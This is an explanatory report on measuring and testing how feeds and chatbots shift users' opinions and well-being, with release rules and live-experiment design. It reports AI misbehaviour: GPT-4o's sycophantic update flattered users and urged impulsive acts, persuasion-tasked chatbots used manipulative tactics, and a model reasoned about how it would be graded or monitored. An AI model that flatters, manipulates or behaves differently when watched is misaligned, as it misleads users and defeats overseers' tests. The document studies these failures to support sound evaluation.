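| Policy attitudes | Drift in political opinion | Questions about specific policies, before and after | News also moves opinion, and no direction is the correct one |
| Feelings towards opponents | Growing hostility between groups | A rating of each side from 0 to 100 | The gap can narrow because people like their own side less |
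| Variety of exposure | Narrowing of topics, sources or viewpoints | The operator's logs | Logs record what people saw, not how it affected them |
| Dependence | Distress without the product, or lost skills | Questionnaires and tests of behaviour | Existing scales may not match users' experience |
| Time away from the product | Lost sleep or company | Diaries, or an invited break from the product | Diaries are inaccurate, and people on a break may use a rival product |

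Satisfaction is the easiest of these to ask about. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven platforms, five of which already used surveys about single items. Participants said it was hard to get any answer but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube responded with a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Wording also matters, as "Does this post make you angry?" and "Would this post make people angry?" often get different answers. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether a post was "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. An operator can therefore search for the question that supports a decision it has already made, which is a reason to fix the wording first.

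Early satisfaction ratings can be especially misleading for chatbots. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make it warmer and more eager for a relationship, or colder and more formal. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the same period, and faster with the warm versions. A single early rating would have overstated people's lasting approval and missed their growing attachment. Ratings also miss harms that people enjoy, as with the distorting conversations that Claude users approved of.

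A feed can change one political measure without changing another, so one measure cannot replace another. The algorithmic feed that Gauthier and colleagues tested changed policy opinions but, as Stray and colleagues note, not hostility between the parties. The rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced that hostility but had no detectable effect on news knowledge, even when the rankings added news to the feed. Participants' ratings of the two parties moved 1.5 points closer together, partly because people rated their own party lower, so an operator should report both ratings as well as the gap between them.

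Dependence is the hardest of the eight to define. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 chatbot users aged 18 to 25, of whom 74 said they felt dependent. On existing scales, many of which draw on clinical ideas of addiction, these 74 did not score as dependent. Participants described dependence as constant use, saving effort and handing over tasks, and worried about losing abilities. An operator would want to know that people feel they can no longer write an email alone, even if some of them used the word "dependent" loosely.

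Other scales focus on emotion. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026) asks people whether they would feel sad and anxious about losing their connection with the AI. It also includes the opposite statement, that losing access would cause no distress, which helps identify people who agree with every statement.

Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour by giving people the option to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the study. The 44% who did so reported far more distress at parting than those who left without saying goodbye. But many people also said goodbye to the coldest version of the chatbot, so the test may partly measure politeness.

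Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of people came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. But 23% is less than the 28% expected if the two changes were unrelated, since wanting rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 41%. The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a warm version of the chatbot instead of politics with a cold one.

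All the survey measures share three further problems:

- Non-response: Stray and colleagues received 16,823 answers to their first survey and 3,739 to their last. People left every group at similar rates, so the comparison between groups was still fair, but those who stay for three surveys may not resemble other users. A single question inside the feed, which the researchers also used, asks less of people.
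- Social desirability: people give answers that reflect well on them. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this by asking 20 young adults to design a feed for an invented person. The participants chose more reliable posts than an engagement-based feed would have. This may show what they think other people should read, however, and not what they want themselves.
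- Influence from the questions: a news quiz may prompt people to read the news, and a question about loneliness may make them dwell on it. An operator can survey a random half of users only at the end and check whether their answers differ from those of people who also answered at the start.

### Assembling a set and fixing the thresholds

Few users will answer eight questionnaires, so an operator should choose the few measures that match the routes of influence it has traced. The sets below are examples. Each threshold is the largest harm the operator would accept, measured against users who did not get the change.

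| Product | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| News feed | Next-day answer to "Was this post worth your time?" | Fall of 0.05 SD |
| News feed | Accuracy on six questions about recent news | Fall of 0.05 SD |
| News feed | Opinions on five policies | Shift of 0.05 SD in either direction |
| News feed | Gap between ratings of the two sides | Widening of 1 point out of 100 |
| News feed | Number of sources each user sees, from logs | Fall of 5% |
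| Chatbot | Users who are wrong but sure about something they discussed | Rise of 1 percentage point |
| Chatbot | Users who regret acting on advice a week later | Rise of 1 percentage point |
| Chatbot | Distress at losing access, and confidence in working alone | Worsening of 0.05 SD on either |
| Chatbot | Time spent with other people | Fall of 5 minutes a day |

A threshold has to be small enough to catch realistic effects. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move outcomes such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. A limit of 0.2 SD, which psychologists conventionally call small, would almost never stop a launch. Comparing a threshold with something familiar also helps. The gap between Americans' ratings of the two parties has widened by about 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so a 1-point increase equals more than a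 year and a half of that trend.

The operator must also decide how to treat uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 0.05 SD and 6,300 people in each group answer. The 95% confidence interval then extends about 0.035 SD on either side of the estimate. If the estimated harm is 0.02 SD, the interval runs from −0.015 to 0.055. The change should fail because the data are compatible with a harm above the limit, although many companies would launch because the harm is not statistically significant. A change with an estimated harm of 0.01 SD would pass, because its interval ends at 0.045.

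Staff should write these rules down before they see any results, because measures often disagree. In Stray and colleagues' experiment, adding posts from credible news sources reduced partisan hostility by 0.044 SD but worsened people's reported experience of the platforms by 0.068 SD. Without a rule, staff could justify either launching or rejecting this change by choosing which figure to cite. An operator that had already set a limit of 0.05 SD on worse experience would have rejected it. Promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones reduced hostility by almost as much, with no significant decline in experience. Before choosing this ranking, an operator would still have to check that the confidence interval for experience stayed within the limit.

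Finally, because an average can hide a large change in a few people, the operator should apply the thresholds separately to groups that are more at risk. Cunningham and colleagues note that diet videos may be harmless to most people but not to someone with an eating disorder. For a feed, the groups might include teenagers and the heaviest users, and for a chatbot, people who were already lonely or in distress. The operator must define these groups using data collected before the change. Otherwise the heavy-user group would include people who became heavy users because of the change, while its comparison group would not.

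Estimates for small groups are imprecise. If 5% of the 6,300 respondents on each side are vulnerable, the comparison is between about 315 people on each side, and the interval widens to about ±0.16 SD. Even if the estimated harm were zero, the interval would extend past a limit of 0.05 SD. The operator can invite many more people from these groups to answer, or accept a looser limit and say so publicly, but it can't treat an imprecise estimate as evidence that these groups are safe.

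## Testing a change before release

Once an operator has set limits on the harm it will accept, it has to test each change against those limits before releasing it to most users. Tests that involve no users should come first, because the more realistic tests expose real people to a version that may harm them.

| Step | What staff do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Written prediction | State whom the change could affect, by what route, and which result would show it | Effects nobody thought of |
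| Automated behaviour tests | Run the new version on fixed cases and grade its output | Behaviour that builds up over a long conversation |
| Simulated long conversations | Have another model play the user for many turns | Reactions that only real people have |
| Expert hands-on review | Talk to the chatbot for hours, or read the feeds of test accounts | Rare failures, and harm to people unlike the experts |
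| Study with consenting participants | Randomly assign volunteers to versions and measure what changes in them | Slow effects, and effects on people too vulnerable to recruit |
| Small live test | Give the new version to a small random share of users | Rare or slow effects |
| Release decision | Compare all the results with the limits | Anything the other steps missed |

Writing down a prediction is useful mainly because it shows staff which tests are missing. Suppose they want to give replies more weight in ranking a local feed. They might predict that accusations like the one about the school run will rise from 20% to at most 25% of the local posts people see, and that trust in neighbours will fall by less than 0.05 standard deviations. If nobody at the company measures trust in neighbours, staff will find that out before the release.

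### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

One well-documented failure of pre-release testing involved an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in spring 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from a New York Times investigation that interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

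OpenAI's existing review process included automated tests of ability and personality, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff and a small A/B test. But the safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and staff used tests for faults such as deception more to track progress than to stop a release. No release test measured sycophancy, although the company's published rules for its models discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time.

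The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that pass testing separately can still make training favour flattery when combined, so an operator has to test the combined version too. As an invented example, suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.30 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes gives the flattering answer 0.12 points. One or two changes leave the frank answer ahead, since two add only 0.24 points. All three add 0.36, so training then favours the flattering answer.

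Engineers made many versions of the update and chose a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety for the A/B test. One of these, known internally as HH, did best. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and thought something was off. OpenAI's account and the Times's differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, people who had used the model objected, and the company launched it anyway because of the A/B test results.

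The results of OpenAI's A/B tests were weaker evidence than they seemed. The tests measured thumbs-ups, preferences between answers and patterns of use. Training had already rewarded the model for thumbs-ups, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well.

The release and its reversal took less than a week:

- Thursday 24 April: OpenAI began the rollout.
- Friday 25 April: the rollout was complete.
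- Sunday 27 April: after two days of monitoring, the company concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Users were complaining of absurd flattery, and the chatbot had told someone who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Late that night, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation.
- Monday 28 April: a full rollback began and took about 24 hours.

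OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. That may help explain why users in the A/B test liked a model that the most vocal users hated within two days, since compliments that are pleasant at first can become tiresome with repetition.

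The version OpenAI restored in the rollback was also flawed. It was GG, from late March, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. Comparing a new version only with the current one would miss this kind of drift over several updates.

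OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on review, improve its automated and A/B tests, and offer an optional early trial of some updates. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

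### Whether the promised changes held

OpenAI started measuring sycophancy. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an October 2026 Hungarian news report from PCWPlus, gives the company's own figures. OpenAI found sycophantic answers in 14.5% of targeted tests of GPT-4o and in under 6% with its successor, GPT-5, released in August 2025. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that some users still find the flattery as bad as ever, although the reporter's own five trials suggested otherwise.

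The company was slower to test for related problems. It had named emotional reliance as a concern in its account of the April failure, but it released GPT-5 before it had release tests for emotional reliance or for conversations with people showing signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives later results from these tests. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests.) On deliberately hard cases, the August version followed OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance 50.7% of the time and its rules on mental health 27.3% of the time. An October update raised these figures to 97.6% and 92.6%. In November 2025, with GPT-5.1, OpenAI added both tests to its review before release.

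Commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Such a goal gives staff a reason to favour whichever version brings people back, as HH did, though it does not prove that anyone weakened a safety test.

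A launch in August 2026 tested the promise about blocking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports the share of replies that kept to the company's rules in long conversations where simulated users pushed the chatbot towards harmful answers.

| Simulated long conversations | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
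| Emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |

The share of Sol's replies about self-harm that broke the rules rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI released the model anyway because live experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It said it would keep monitoring and look into why the two kinds of test gave different results.

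As in April 2025, a good live result outweighed a warning, but this decision had a better basis. The live experiment measured the harm itself, not just whether users were pleased. The model also had benefits, such as roughly 60% fewer factual errors on difficult questions. However, a small live test can easily miss a rare harm. If a dangerous reply occurs in one conversation in 10,000 and the new model doubles the rate, an operator testing 100,000 conversations in each group would expect 10 such replies from the old model and 20 from the new one. A standard significance test would miss that difference more than half the time. OpenAI did not report the size of its experiment alongside the result.

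The same system card has no section on sycophancy, the fault that caused the 2025 rollback. OpenAI may test for it internally, but outsiders cannot tell whether the August models are more or less sycophantic than earlier ones.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

Automated tests grade what a model writes but can't show whether it changes people's beliefs or behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) measured both in nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each study covered one topic (public policy, finance or health) in one country.

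Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100, such as whether police should use live facial recognition, how to split money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two supplements they preferred. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

- No AI: people turned over cards that favoured one side.
- No explicit steering: people had at least five exchanges with a chatbot that had a hidden goal of persuading them. Its instructions did not tell it to use manipulative tactics, and they forbade it to deceive people or invent false information.
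- Explicit steering: the chatbot had a similar hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.

Afterwards, participants gave their views again and chose whether to act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

The researchers define a model's propensity as the share of its replies that contain a manipulative tactic. They counted eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and making people doubt their own perception. Efficacy is an odds ratio that compares how often people changed their beliefs or acted after talking with the model with how often people did so after seeing the cards. On policy, 232 people in the group without explicit steering changed sides and 276 did not, which gives odds of 0.84.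 With cards the odds were 0.46, so the odds ratio is 0.84 / 0.46, or 1.83.

| Outcome | Cards | AI, no explicit steering (odds ratio) | AI, explicit steering (odds ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
| Donated to a campaign group | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Switched main investment | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
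| Invested their bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The largest effect was on people who already leaned towards the investment that the chatbot or cards favoured. With the cards, 17% of them moved at least halfway from their starting position to the end of the scale. With the chatbot, 42% did so without explicit steering (odds ratio 3.53) and 49% with it (odds ratio 4.76). The differences between the chatbot and the cards on donations and supplement trials could be due to chance, as could the lower rate of switching supplements without explicit steering.

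The cards were also one-sided, so these figures show how much more a chatbot influences people than a short one-sided text does, rather than its influence compared with no persuasion. The figures also depend on how persuasive the cards were. The health cards looked like customer reviews and worked unusually well, which may partly explain why the chatbot seemed weakest on health. A "change of sides" can be small, since moving from 49 to 51 counts.

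### Why propensity did not predict efficacy

The policy studies were the only ones in which the researchers measured how often the chatbot used manipulative tactics. It used one in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% without, but the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. Across all three domains, they differed significantly on 3 of 12 outcomes.

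Akbulut and colleagues fairly conclude that there is no clean mapping between the two measures, but the tactics may still have had an effect. Explicit steering had the higher odds ratio on 11 of the 12 outcomes and tied on the other. The same people contributed to several of these outcomes, so the pattern is only suggestive. It is consistent with a small additional effect that studies of this size can't reliably detect.

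This may be because some tactics backfire. People were less likely to change their beliefs when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked an opposing group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. But the chatbot may have appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting. None of the tactics was significantly associated with what people did afterwards.

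Much persuasion may need no manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which the amount of factual material in a chatbot's answers was one of the main sources of its influence. A chatbot that selects accurate facts for one side can change people's views substantially while showing few problems on a test for manipulative tactics.

User ratings would not have exposed the difference either. In the policy studies, people rated the explicitly manipulative chatbot 4.24 out of 5 for helpfulness and the other one 4.25. Ratings for balance differed slightly more, at 3.50 and 3.70. An operator comparing only helpfulness would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot, even though it used manipulative tactics less than a third as often.

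### What the studies say about unintended influence

The group without explicit steering resembles the assistants with sales goals discussed earlier. Its chatbot had a side to promote but no instructions to manipulate, and it used manipulative tactics even though it was forbidden to deceive. On policy and finance, it changed people's minds almost as often as the manipulative version did. Operators therefore can't assume that a product has little influence just because their instructions to it are harmless.

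But this group doesn't represent an ordinary chatbot answering a question, because the researchers had given the model a side to argue for. Simulated conversations, in which another language model played the participant, give better evidence about ordinary chatbots. The chatbot used manipulative tactics in 1.9% of replies when its task was to help the user decide, 22.3% when it had a persuasive goal, and 64.5% when it was also told to manipulate. No real people took part, so these results don't show how much a neutral assistant changes anyone's beliefs.

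An operator that adapts the design should add a group that uses the product as it would be released, with its real instructions, and include people who receive balanced information and people who receive none. The sample would have to be much larger. With about 500 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for a difference in the share who change sides is roughly ±6 percentage points. That is enough to detect most of the effects on belief in the policy and finance studies, but narrowing the interval to ±1 point would take about 19,000 people per group.

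Results from one country may also not hold in another. People in India differed significantly from people in the United Kingdom or the United States on 22 of 24 comparisons. In the policy and health studies, people in India were less likely to become more certain of an existing view and more likely to act on their view. However, the researchers combined the chatbot and card groups for this analysis, so the differences may reflect how people in each country generally answer surveys and spend small sums, rather than how the AI affected them.

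King says that Google DeepMind has used these methods to test models including Gemini 3 Pro. The company has also added an exploratory threshold to its safety framework for manipulation capabilities that someone could misuse to cause severe harm. A product could stay well below this threshold and still slightly shift the opinions of millions of people, so an operator concerned about unintended influence needs stricter limits of its own.

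### How far to trust model graders and simulated users

Most operators can't recruit thousands of people to test every update, so they rely on language models to play users and grade the replies. Akbulut and colleagues checked their grader against human judgement. On clear examples it was right 94.8% of the time. On difficult ones, which an earlier version of the grader had flagged as manipulative, it agreed with human raters only 57.3% of the time, and the raters disagreed with 30% of its flags. Because the difficult set contained only replies that the earlier version had flagged, it can't reveal manipulation that version missed.

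Human raters are also an unreliable standard. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the experts scored 0.15 with the grader and −0.046 with ordinary raters. The researchers take this as a sign that the grader is more stable than lay judgement. That may be true, but 0.15 is still very low. Operators can use such a grader to compare two versions of a model if it makes similar errors on both, but they should not treat its output as the true rate of manipulation.

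Simulated users were useful for comparing conditions but not for estimating rates. The chatbot used manipulative tactics more than twice as often with simulated users as with real people in both groups where it had a persuasive goal. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how real and simulated users behave.

Scores can also mislead when they count only replies, because a small share of bad replies can affect many conversations. OpenAI's figures for long conversations are shares of replies. In the August test of GPT-5.6 Sol, 3.9% of replies encouraged emotional reliance. If such replies fall at random, about 55% of 20-reply conversations contain at least one. With the June model's 1.1%, the figure is about 20%. Real users would meet such replies much less often, because OpenAI chose hard cases, but the example shows why an operator should report both the share of bad replies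 and the share of conversations that contain one.

OpenAI also built those tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly, which biases the comparison in favour of a new model. Suppose two models each fail at random, and independently, in 10% of conversations. On a test made only from the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 90%, although they are equally good. Some of the improvement between August and October 2025 may come from this effect. An operator can avoid it by adding new cases chosen without looking at how either model performs on them.

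Small tests can hide real changes. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that its score on eating disorders among under-18s had risen from 0.635 to 0.808, but that the difference was not statistically significant. In a simple comparison, a gap that large would usually be significant with more than about 50 cases per model. If the test had fewer cases than that, it would also fail to detect a serious decline.

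A model may also behave better because it recognises a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes cases in which the model's written reasoning discussed how someone would grade or monitor it. The company cautions that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. Test cases that closely resemble ordinary conversations should reduce this problem but may not eliminate it.

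Outside testers can help because they choose different cases and apply different standards. The same system card reports better results than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of tests for under-18s, including emotional reliance. A month later, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that Common Sense Media had found failures in five key areas of OpenAI's chatbot for teenagers. A model can improve on its predecessor and still be unsafe by an outsider's standard, so a release rule needs absolute limits as well as comparisons with earlier models.

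### A release rule

The operator should write its rule before testing begins. It should state which results block a release and who can override the block, as in this example:

| Result | Consequence | Who may override it |
|---|---|---|
| A predicted effect has no test | No live test until there is one | Nobody |
| Replies that encourage self-harm or delusions become more common, or the tests can't rule out a rise above the limit | Release blocked | The head of safety, under the conditions below |
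| Sycophancy or emotional reliance exceeds its limit | Release blocked | The head of safety, under the conditions below |
| An expert reviewer thinks that something is wrong with the model's behaviour | Release blocked until staff have identified the behaviour and measured it | The head of safety, after replying to the reviewer in writing |
| Harm to participants' beliefs or well-being may exceed the limit | Release blocked | Nobody, so staff must change the product or run a larger study |
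| Approval, use or return visits rise | Does not lift any block | Not applicable |

The head of safety's targets and pay should not depend on how much people use the product. An override should require either stronger evidence about the same harm or proof that delay would leave users exposed to a worse one. It should also come with written reasons and expire on a set date unless monitoring supports it.

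Under this rule, the testers' unease would have blocked the April 2025 update regardless of the A/B results. The self-harm result would also have blocked GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, but the head of safety could have released it after a live experiment large enough to detect a similar rise in dangerous replies.

A rule with no overrides would sometimes keep people on a more dangerous model. OpenAI's October 2025 update greatly improved the chatbot's replies to people in distress, but its rate of false answers on a factual test rose from 49% to 52%. Blocking every decline would have kept the August version in use. False alarms can also block a harmless update. If it faces 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. Staff can repeat a failed test on new cases, but the rule must set in advance how many repeats they may run and how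 they will combine the results. Otherwise they can keep testing until the model passes.

The rule should also cover weak evidence of harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that after the four-week trial of ChatGPT use, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the idea stalled for months. Their doubts were reasonable, since the finding about heavy users was only a correlation, and the sleep-reminder experiment shows that a well-meant prompt can backfire. Both are reasons to test break prompts soon rather than drop the idea. A release rule can set a deadline for someone to either test a proposed safeguard or explain in writing why not.

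Finally, the operator should compare each version with a fixed older one as well as with the current one. If the limit is a rise of 2 percentage points in sycophantic replies per update, five updates that each add 1 point will all pass, although together they add 5. Staff must have checked the older version too, because it may already have the problem, as GPT-4o did before the April update made it more sycophantic. Some harms develop too slowly for any test before release to detect, so the operator also needs to keep holdout groups for months.

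## Running live experiments that can detect changes of opinion

An effect on opinion may take weeks to appear and may never show in engagement data. To detect it, an operator has to randomly assign users to different versions of the live product, keep them there, ask them what they think, and account for everyone who drops out or ignores the assignment. Gauthier and colleagues' 2023 experiment comparing X's algorithmic and chronological feeds is a useful model because they worked without X's help and published the details of each step.

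### The experiment on X

In July 2023, the survey company YouGov contacted 13,265 members of its US panel. It kept only people who used X at least several times a month, and 6,043 of those who agreed to take part completed a first survey. During that survey, each person was randomly assigned one of the two feeds. X already let every user choose between them, so the researchers only had to pay people $2.50 each to stay on the assigned feed and answer a second survey. About seven weeks later, 4,965 had done so.

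Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. Randomly assigning participants to a feed therefore created two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off.

| | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Switched algorithm off | Stayed algorithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of priorities that Republicans stress | 37.8% | 42.5% | 44.3% | 43.3% |
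| Call investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 22.4% | 23.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 40.2% | 41.0% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on looked much like those who had used it all along. Only the people who stayed on the chronological feed stood out.

Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 SD in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size moves the person in the middle to about the 55th percentile of the original distribution. Switching the algorithm off changed the index by 0.02 SD, which could easily be chance. Neither switch had a detectable effect on party loyalty or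 hostility to opponents. The shift seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views barely changing, but the sample was too small to compare these groups reliably.

### Surveys, compliance, dropout and spillover

Asking people the same questions before and after an experiment makes the estimate more precise because it removes existing differences between them. Gauthier and colleagues asked about party loyalty and hostility in both surveys, but about policy, Trump and Ukraine only in the second. The confidence interval works out at about ±0.035 SD for the repeated questions and ±0.085 SD for the others. Asking only once avoids influencing people with the first survey, but it doesn't measure how any individual's views changed. The 0.12 SD is a difference between groups in the second survey, and only random assignment justifies attributing it to the feed.

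Some people don't use the version that researchers assign. On X, 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Comparing only these people would be a mistake, because those who leave a feed may differ from those who stay with it. An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this problem by keeping everyone in their assigned group, whatever they did afterwards, but it also dilutes the effect. If a feed moves opinions by 0.10 SD, but 15% of each group spend the whole time on the other feed, exposure differs by 70 percentage points (85% minus 15%) and the measured effect is 0.07 SD. Operators often need this diluted figure, since some users will also turn a feature off after launch. Gauthier and colleagues separately estimated the effect on people who complied and got similar results.

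Dropout can undo the randomisation. About 22% of participants on each feed never answered the second survey. Dropout was 22.7% among those who had to change feeds and 20.9% among those who did not. The researchers checked whether such gaps could explain their results by calculating Lee bounds, which remove the surplus respondents from the group that kept more people, first assuming they gave the highest answers and then assuming they gave the lowest. Here the surplus would be about 2.3% of that group. On a bell curve, removing that many people from one end moves the average by nearly 0.06 SD. An effect of 0.12 SD would survive this, but an effect of 0.05 SD might not, so an operator looking for small effects has to keep dropout almost equal between groups.

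Spillover is harder to correct afterwards. When someone on the algorithmic feed reposts an angry post they found there, their followers on the chronological feed see it too, which makes the groups more alike. An operator can reduce the problem by randomising whole communities instead of individuals, so that most friends get the same version. This makes the estimate less precise, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. With m respondents per community and a correlation of ρ between their answers, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ to compensate. With 100 respondents per town and a correlation of 0.01, the experiment needs almost twice as many people.

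### Why a switch-off test can miss past influence

An experiment that only turned off X's algorithmic feed would have found no political effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm changes whom people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, it showed 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People who switched the algorithm on began following more conservative activists, and those accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. These chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

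Suppose a ranker introduces someone to 20 activists during their first year, and they follow all 20. Switching the ranker off stops further introductions, but the person still follows those 20 accounts. If researchers then compare this person with a similar user whose ranker stays on, they will find little difference, because both have already changed. The test measures only the effect of removing the ranker from then on, so it misses the changes the ranker had already caused.

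The evidence for this mechanism is indirect, because no participant was asked to switch the algorithm on and then off again. The University of St. Gallen's press statement, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), presents followed accounts as the explanation for the asymmetry, but the paper claims only that they help explain it. Opinions might also persist on their own once formed.

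People who had chosen the chronological feed may also react differently to the algorithm. They were slightly older, more often had a degree and relied on X more for hard news. Weighting the groups to match on such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but the surveys did not measure everything that might matter, such as a wish for control. Chance is less likely to explain the asymmetry. If the two effects were equal and opposite, the estimates would add up to roughly zero, but they add up to 0.14 SD, nearly three times the standard error of the sum.

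An operator can avoid self-selection by randomly giving some new users a chronological feed when they sign up. New users also have no history with the algorithm.

### What other researchers made of the result

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), four researchers praised the experiment's design but warned against generalising from its results. Ramón Salaverría of the University of Navarra noted that a seven-week experiment cannot show the effect of years of use. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid pointed out that X's algorithm keeps changing and that the study covered people who already used X often, not newcomers.

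Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome argued that the effect seems to work through engagement and amplification rather than direct ideological persuasion. These explanations overlap, because amplification changes what people read, but their opinions move only if something they read persuades them or makes an issue seem more important. Quattrociocchi is right that the result does not require a political motive. A ranker optimised only for engagement can push opinion in whichever direction the most engaging posts lean.

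A more serious weakness is that the switch-on experiment included only 1,206 people. The researchers' budget, not a formal calculation, determined the sample size. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, so the true shift may be closer to the lower end of the interval. The result needs to be replicated with a larger sample.

### The Facebook and Instagram study of 2020

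An earlier and much larger experiment found no such shift. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to move randomly chosen volunteers from an algorithmic to a chronological feed for three months. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) summarises the results. The volunteers spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. But the experiment detected no change in polarisation, knowledge of the election or turnout. The confidence interval for hostility to opponents extended only about 0.03 standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

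This rules out a large effect of removing the algorithm for a few months, but not past influence, because the volunteers kept the friends and pages they already had. Iyer notes that their friends also remained on algorithmic feeds, which affected what those friends shared. Milli and colleagues add that the experiment could not capture how ranking changes what people choose to post.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues later questioned the comparison group. Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithmic feed around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues had not reported them. In a separate set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after the election.

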